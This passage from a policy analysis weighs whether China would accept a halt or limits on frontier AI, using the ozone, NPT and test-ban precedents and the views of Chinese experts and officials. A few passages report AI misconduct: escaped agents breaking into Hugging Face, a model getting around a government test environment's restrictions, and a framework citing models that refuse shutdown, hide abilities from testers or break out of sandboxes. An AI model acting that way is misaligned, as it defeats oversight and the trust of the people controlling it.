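Stockpiling could also begin before a limit takes effect. Barnett expects that governments that foresee a ban might hide chips so they could keep developing AI after it started. A short limit with a credible end gives them less reason to do this than a ban without one.

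### Conditions instead of dates

Many supporters of a halt would rather end it when a standard is met than on a set date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the proposal is not "a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

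A ban that ends only when a condition is met stays in force if the research is late. But the Statement does not specify who decides that scientists agree or that the public approves. The institute released a poll of Americans with it, in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. If American opinion had to change before the ban could end, the United States would have a veto over ending it. An international panel of scientists could judge scientific agreement more fairly. Public approval would need a separate test in each country, and Chinese officials would want to run their own.

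At least two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. An end that depends on conditions is therefore labelled *endorsed*, though only for a ban on superintelligence. Their signatures do not show whether they would have preferred a fixed date, or would accept the same condition in a treaty that limits today's models.

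Zeng Yi, who wants a central role for the United Nations, signed the March 2023 open letter that proposed a six-month pause. That May, he told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that six months was worth trying and much better than no preparation, but not enough to think through the risks and guard against them. He worried that the pause would be too short, which is the opposite of the fear that a limit will never end.

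Zeng returned to the subject in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He said it was better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety, and that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He did not say when a slowdown should end. China Daily's editors described the Statement's ban as "temporary", although it has no end date and would last for ever if its conditions were never met.

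MIRI's collection of Chinese statements on AI governance contains nothing about expiry dates, so a sunset clause in an AI treaty is labeled *no statement found*. That label is weaker evidence here than for the other features, because Chinese specialists may have discussed the question in Chinese-language work that foreign collections overlook.

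## Whether better terms would change Beijing's answer

Beijing could reject a limit even if American negotiators built all five features into it. People who study Chinese policy disagree about why it has objected so far, and if some of their explanations are right, redrafting the terms would not help.

### Fair terms or full speed

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She said so in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a few days after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. On this reading, Chinese leaders object to the conditions attached to a limit and might accept a limit without them.

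Chinese officials were talking about keeping AI under control well before the leading American companies proposed a slowdown, which is good evidence that their concern is real. In its July 2026 memo, MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Beijing's answer to a fair offer is unknown, because the American government has not publicly offered it a slowdown on any terms.

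China's leaders may not have settled on an answer either. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that AI safety had risen much higher on the agenda but that leaders had not made up their minds about it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is much more pessimistic. Before a summit between Trump and Xi, he predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes him as rating China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments as "low". The full-speed reading, which goes further, is that Chinese leaders have already decided to develop AI as fast as they can and complain about the terms because that sounds better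 than refusing outright.

Some evidence suggests that better terms might not change Beijing's answer. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies, whatever they think about the risks. A China specialist told Axios that Beijing had used the AI talks under President Biden mainly to gather information about the United States.

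Beijing's complaint that the present offer is unfair does not show whether it would accept better terms, because a government that would never sign even a fair agreement has reason to make the same complaint as one that would.

People who call the complaint tactical may also mean either that Beijing is bargaining and would accept some terms, probably less favorable than those it asks for, or that it has decided on full speed and would accept none. McGuire recommends a narrow dialogue together with "maximum pressure on export controls", which he thinks could shift Beijing's calculations, so he must believe that its answer can change. Schaefer's account suggests that fairer terms might change it, while McGuire expects that only worse consequences for refusing would. China has changed its mind about treaties before, and usually both fairer terms and the consequences of refusing played a part.

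### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have raised its use to about 330,000 tonnes a year, close to a third of world use at the time.

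China stayed out anyway. Chinese and Indian officials pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and that Western chemical companies would own the substitutes and charge for them. Letting developing countries keep growing their use for a decade did not help them pay for switching afterwards.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, with 160 million dollars for the first three years and up to 80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. They promised to transfer substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals on fair and favourable conditions, and gave developing countries half the seats on the committee that ran the fund. They also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined the treaty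 in June 1991.

Meanwhile, staying outside the treaty had become more expensive. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries that had not joined, and they planned to extend the ban to products such as refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A Chinese factory that kept using them would soon have had an obsolete product and fewer places to sell it.

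The timing does not show whether the trade ban or the fund persuaded China. The ban had been in the text since 1987 without persuading it, which suggests that the fund made the difference, but the ban took effect only a few months before the London meeting. McGuire could therefore cite the ban as support, and Schaefer the fund.

China mostly kept its promise to phase out CFCs, ending nearly all production in 2007, ahead of its 2010 deadline. About a decade later, scientists using air samples from South Korea and Japan traced new emissions of one banned chemical to eastern China, where some factories were apparently still making or using it. The authorities cracked down and the emissions fell. An AI agreement would need some equivalent of those air samples, because companies can break the rules even when their government keeps its word.

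In the ozone case, a grace period was not enough for China until someone supplied the means to use it. A right to catch up in AI would likewise not be enough without access to chips. The ozone agreement's clause tying compliance to aid is also a precedent for releasing China from an AI limit if Washington withheld what it had promised.

Compensating China for accepting AI limits would be harder than compensating it for giving up ozone-depleting refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol. In 1991 China was poor, and the protocol's fund could buy it substitutes that worked just as well. No one sells a harmless substitute for a frontier model, and Congress would be unlikely to approve development aid for what is now the world's second-largest economy. Refrigerants also had no bearing on which country was stronger.

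### Joining a treaty it had called unfair

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is harder to reconcile with the fair-terms reading. China joined in March 1992 under the same text it had denounced in the 1960s, and it could have joined as a recognised nuclear state at any time.

China's circumstances had changed a great deal by the time it decided to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Western governments had isolated Beijing after the army killed protesters there in June 1989. Premier Li Peng announced the decision in August 1991, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since the killings. France had said two months earlier that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five nuclear states outside the treaty. Inspectors in Iraq had just uncovered a secret weapons programme, and the United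 States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to cut their long-range arsenals, which went some way towards the reductions China had demanded. None of these changes made the Non-Proliferation Treaty less discriminatory, though historians can disagree about how much each one mattered.

Beijing therefore joined despite two decades of complaint, once membership had few drawbacks and staying out had more. This is reason to doubt that Chinese complaints of unfairness can be taken at face value, or that Chinese objections are permanent.

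China gave up little by joining the treaty because the treaty did not cap its arsenal. It would give up much more under an AI limit that applied to Chinese laboratories. The closest AI parallel to the treaty would be an agreement that recognised the United States and China as frontier states and restrained everyone else. China is close enough to the frontier to want that status.

### Signing the test ban

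The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest of these precedents to an AI freeze, because China agreed to stop testing while far behind. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union more than 700, and China 45. Weapon designers learn from tests, so a ban preserved a large American advantage in knowledge.

China bargained hard over the terms of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. It wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, such as those used to dig canals, and settled for a chance to raise the question at a review to be held ten years after the treaty took effect. It also wanted inspections to be difficult to start. A draft would have let a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member council approve one, and China got the threshold raised to 30 votes. It failed to stop governments from using evidence from their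 own satellites. If China had only wanted an excuse to refuse the treaty, it could have used that one, but it signed on 24 September 1996, the first day it could.

China had also used the negotiations to give itself what was in effect a catch-up allowance. It kept testing after the United States and Russia had stopped, and outside experts think it was perfecting smaller warheads. Its last test was on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the signing, when it was still well short of parity.

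Three years later the US Senate voted the treaty down. Neither country has ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until they and several others do. Each reading can explain China's delay. Beijing may be waiting for Washington, as a government that cared about equal terms would, or it may like getting credit for signing without taking on the legal duty. American officials have accused China of secret testing since 1996. China denies this, and the treaty's monitoring organisation has not confirmed any Chinese test.

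China could stop testing nuclear weapons in 1996 because its leaders thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. Few people believe that any level of AI capability would be enough in the same way, because a better model brings in customers as well as military power. Nuclear tests also shake the ground, so seismometers abroad can usually detect them. An AI agreement would have to rely instead on inspections, which Chinese experts have so far accepted only in part.

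### The case against nuclear comparisons

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that people should stop using the nuclear analogy to reason about AI. In a 2025 paper in a Peking University journal, whose title translates as *Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*, they find two mistakes in the comparison.

One mistake, according to Su and Jia, is to compare AI with nuclear weapons because both stand out from the other technologies of their time. Two technologies can be exceptional without resembling each other. Nuclear technology came from a few secret laboratories and has a narrow range of uses, while AI grows through open-source code and becomes valuable as it spreads. They think AI has more in common with solar power.

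The risks also differ. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but not where someone has hidden it. With AI, Su and Jia write, neither regulators nor developers can say in advance what will go wrong. Rules built to stop one known danger from spreading could therefore miss the real one, while closing off a technology that poorer countries need.

The other mistake is to treat American relations with China like Cold War relations with the Soviet Union. The Soviet and American economies were barely connected, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's trade and supply chains. Many other governments and companies are also involved in AI. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison to win support at home. As an example of a policy that follows from it, they cite the American export framework of January 2025, which they expected to speed up Chinese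 self-reliance.

They also make a version of the ladder-kicking objection. They write that talk of nuclear-style controls reminds countries of how the NPT restricted latecomers, which gives governments a reason to develop AI quickly, before they can be restricted too. If that is right, merely proposing a freeze could speed up the race, and a long public negotiation would be worse than a short private one.

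Part of the argument is weaker for frontier training than for AI in general. The largest training runs still need huge numbers of chips from a few factories, which makes them more like uranium enrichment than solar power. Su and Jia come close to admitting this when they say that controls should apply to the components that let the technology spread, not to its final uses. A register of chips would be a control of that kind.

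They also observe that governments built nuclear controls after frights such as the Cuban missile crisis, and that AI had had none. That was true in 2025. Since then, escaped OpenAI agents have broken into Hugging Face, the American website where developers share models, and in August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Both incidents were minor compared with the Cuban crisis, but the second involved a Chinese model.

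Su and Jia think central control is the wrong tool, and prefer flexible rules that many governments, companies and researchers revise as they learn. Their position fits neither reading of Beijing's objection, because they do not ask for a better place in a treaty that limits AI and nothing suggests that they are hiding a plan to race. If Chinese leaders agree with them, a threshold that stopped the Americans first would be fairer but still unwelcome. A limit triggered by agreed evidence of danger would have a better chance.

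### Whose views reach the leadership

Most of the Chinese support for particular design features comes from experts, so its value depends on how close they are to power.

| Group | Examples | Route to the government | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scientists | Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi | Personal standing; seats on advisory committees | A minority in a policy world focused on growth |
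| Security scholars | Fu Ying, Xiao Qian | Former office; unofficial talks with Americans | They often write for foreign readers |
| Engineers and scholars who advise the state | Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Xue Lan | Briefings and formal advice to leaders | They advise on development as much as on safety |
| Company heads | Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek | Meetings with Xi and the premier | Limits would affect their businesses |

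Several of these people belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that it was a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, set up mainly to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English. It appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, whereas the British institute started with a budget of 50 million pounds a year and more than 100 staff.

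CnAISDA's official status was also unclear. Fu, a former deputy foreign minister, wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had given it. They suspect the Party backed CnAISDA largely to be represented in international discussions. They also think its leading members are sincerely worried and may have influenced Xi's language in 2025.

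The association presents itself differently at home and abroad. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses them. The founding document it presented in Paris in February 2025, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, also differs between versions. The English text calls on scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may threaten human survival. The Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions say the world should have the means to curb dangerous models. The difference may be a translator's choice, but a negotiator who relied on the English would think these experts had gone further than they had at home.

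Expert warnings seem to reach official documents. Zheng, an AI scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned of recursive self-improvement at the World AI Conference that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The official safety framework listed the same danger fourteen months later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a working group with state security bodies as vice-chairs. This group apparently handles AI safety standards. If so, a scientist who studies these risks helps write the standards alongside officials who can get them enforced.

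Experts also adopt language from China's leaders. In April 2025, a Politburo session called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated the list in his July 2026 speech, and the September framework repeats it in its principles. A Chinese expert who uses the phrase now may be expressing a personal view or following Xi, and outsiders have trouble telling which.

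Company heads have different interests. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments that an industry alliance drew up under government guidance. Premier Li Qiang and Xi both met Liang within weeks of DeepSeek's success in January 2025, when the leadership wanted AI to spread quickly through the economy. No safety scientist in the Carnegie study had comparable access that month, although Xi had sent Yao a public letter of praise the year before.

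MIRI's memo needs the same care as the experts' own statements. MIRI campaigns for a halt and compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate, so it collected only favourable quotations. It left out the doubts about verifying a pause that the five Fudan researchers had published in June 2026. It also dated CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after the launch that Singer and colleagues describe.

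The quotations are still useful because they come from many offices over several years. Officials from the ambassador to the president have said that AI could escape control and that countries should build common rules. None of them accepts a ceiling on training or a pause, although Zeng, a scientist, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, according to the memo. Experts have apparently helped put loss of control on the official agenda, but there is no known case of them persuading the leadership to accept a limit on Chinese developers for that reason.

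### One week in September

Within the same few days, Chinese officials warned about runaway AI and dismissed the American proposal to slow AI down. On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The next day, state newspapers and the Foreign Ministry attacked the proposal, and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the third edition of its safety framework.

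TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about recursive self-improvement, the latest in a series of warnings that have become more urgent with each edition. The 2024 edition said that a future AI copying itself and competing with people for control could not be ruled out. The 2025 edition added that such an AI's intelligence might leap forward without warning. The 2026 edition describes incidents that have already happened, including models refusing to shut down, hiding their abilities from testers or breaking out of a test environment into real computer systems.

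The committee can't have written a framework this long in the two days after Amodei's essay. Chinese specialists must have become concerned about recursive self-improvement separately, or at least earlier, so their concern is hard to dismiss as a reply to the Americans.

But TC260 does not conclude that anyone should slow down. Promoting innovation is the "first priority" in its opening principles, and preventing risk is the starting point and final aim of governance. The committee wants controlled trial environments, risk grades, guidelines for developers and a study of common principles for handling catastrophic risks. It names WAICO, the organisation China founded in July, as a place for international cooperation. None of the framework's headings concerns a limit on the size or speed of training.

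The framework also classifies export controls as a safety risk. Its passage on supply chains says that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and cut off chips, software and services. An American plan that combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls would therefore reduce one risk on the Chinese list and increase another.

Supporters of the fair-terms reading would take this as proof that the complaint about chips is more than propaganda, since engineers wrote it into a technical document. Sceptics would answer that if safety is defined broadly enough to include trade policy, Beijing can call almost any American proposal unsafe. The sceptics have a point, but Washington also treats chip sales as a security matter, and the two governments could separate trade from safety if they wanted to.

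The Foreign Ministry changed its tone within a day. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of fearmongering. On 15 September he said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and cited the new framework as China's contribution.

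Guo's two statements are consistent if Beijing rejects American leadership of the effort but not the effort itself. They are also consistent if Beijing plans to sound responsible while changing nothing. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how to frame and rank them. A government can share a fear and still consider falling behind the greater danger, which is probably the simplest explanation of the week's events. If that explanation is right, terms matter to the extent that they reduce this danger.

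### Telling the two readings apart

An American offer with no chip controls would be the most informative test. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks the two readings equally likely. The chance that Beijing would respond with serious talks is 60 per cent on the fair-terms reading and 20 per cent on the full-speed reading, since it might talk for appearance's sake. If serious talks followed, the probability of the fair-terms reading would rise to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent. If Beijing refused, it would fall to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33 per cent. Another editorial about American hegemony would not change these probabilities, because it is equally likely under both readings.

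The offer would have to be specific. The two governments might agree, for example, that neither would let AI systems train their successors without human approval, a rule close to the restriction that Gao Wen said he could accept. Washington could first offer it without adding new chip controls and, if Beijing refused, offer it again with some relief from the existing ones. If Beijing refused the first offer but accepted the second, that would suggest that better terms could change its answer. Two refusals would be strong evidence that Beijing wants to develop AI at full speed, unless Chinese officials gave reasons like Su and Jia's and proposed a different kind of rule.

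Existing controls did not stop China from agreeing to an AI dialogue in May 2026, which ended a two-year break in direct contact on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But agreeing to talk commits China to little. The specialist quoted by Axios suggested watching whether Beijing sends technical experts this time. Sending engineers who test models for the government would be a good sign, particularly if they had authority to discuss results.

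Observers could also check whether Beijing's demands stay the same once someone meets them. In September, the state broadcaster asked for outside audits of American companies. If Washington required such audits and published the results, a government that wanted fair terms should acknowledge this and move on to the next item. A new demand of the same kind would suggest that Beijing wanted an excuse.

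A burst of large Chinese training runs during negotiations would be weaker evidence that Beijing would reject limits than Americans might think. China stopped testing nuclear weapons only eight weeks before it signed the test ban.

Domestic restraint would be harder to fake, because it costs Chinese companies money whether or not Americans are watching. China's Foreign Ministry has said that work on broader AI legislation is speeding up. A law letting officials suspend a dangerous training run at a Chinese laboratory, together with one public use of it, would be hard to explain if Beijing were set on developing AI at full speed. Some smaller steps have already happened. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletters for September and October 2026 cover a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance and new Chinese export controls on AI. The export controls weaken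 any claim that Beijing objects to such controls in principle, and they mean it now accepts that some AI should not go to everyone.

An accident at a Chinese laboratory would be the most revealing test of Beijing's position. Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's approach to releasing open models. Based on its conduct in the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects it to close itself off rather than share what happened. If it instead used the new incident channel to warn Washington about a Chinese model, it would be giving a rival embarrassing information for the sake of safety, before any treaty required it to.
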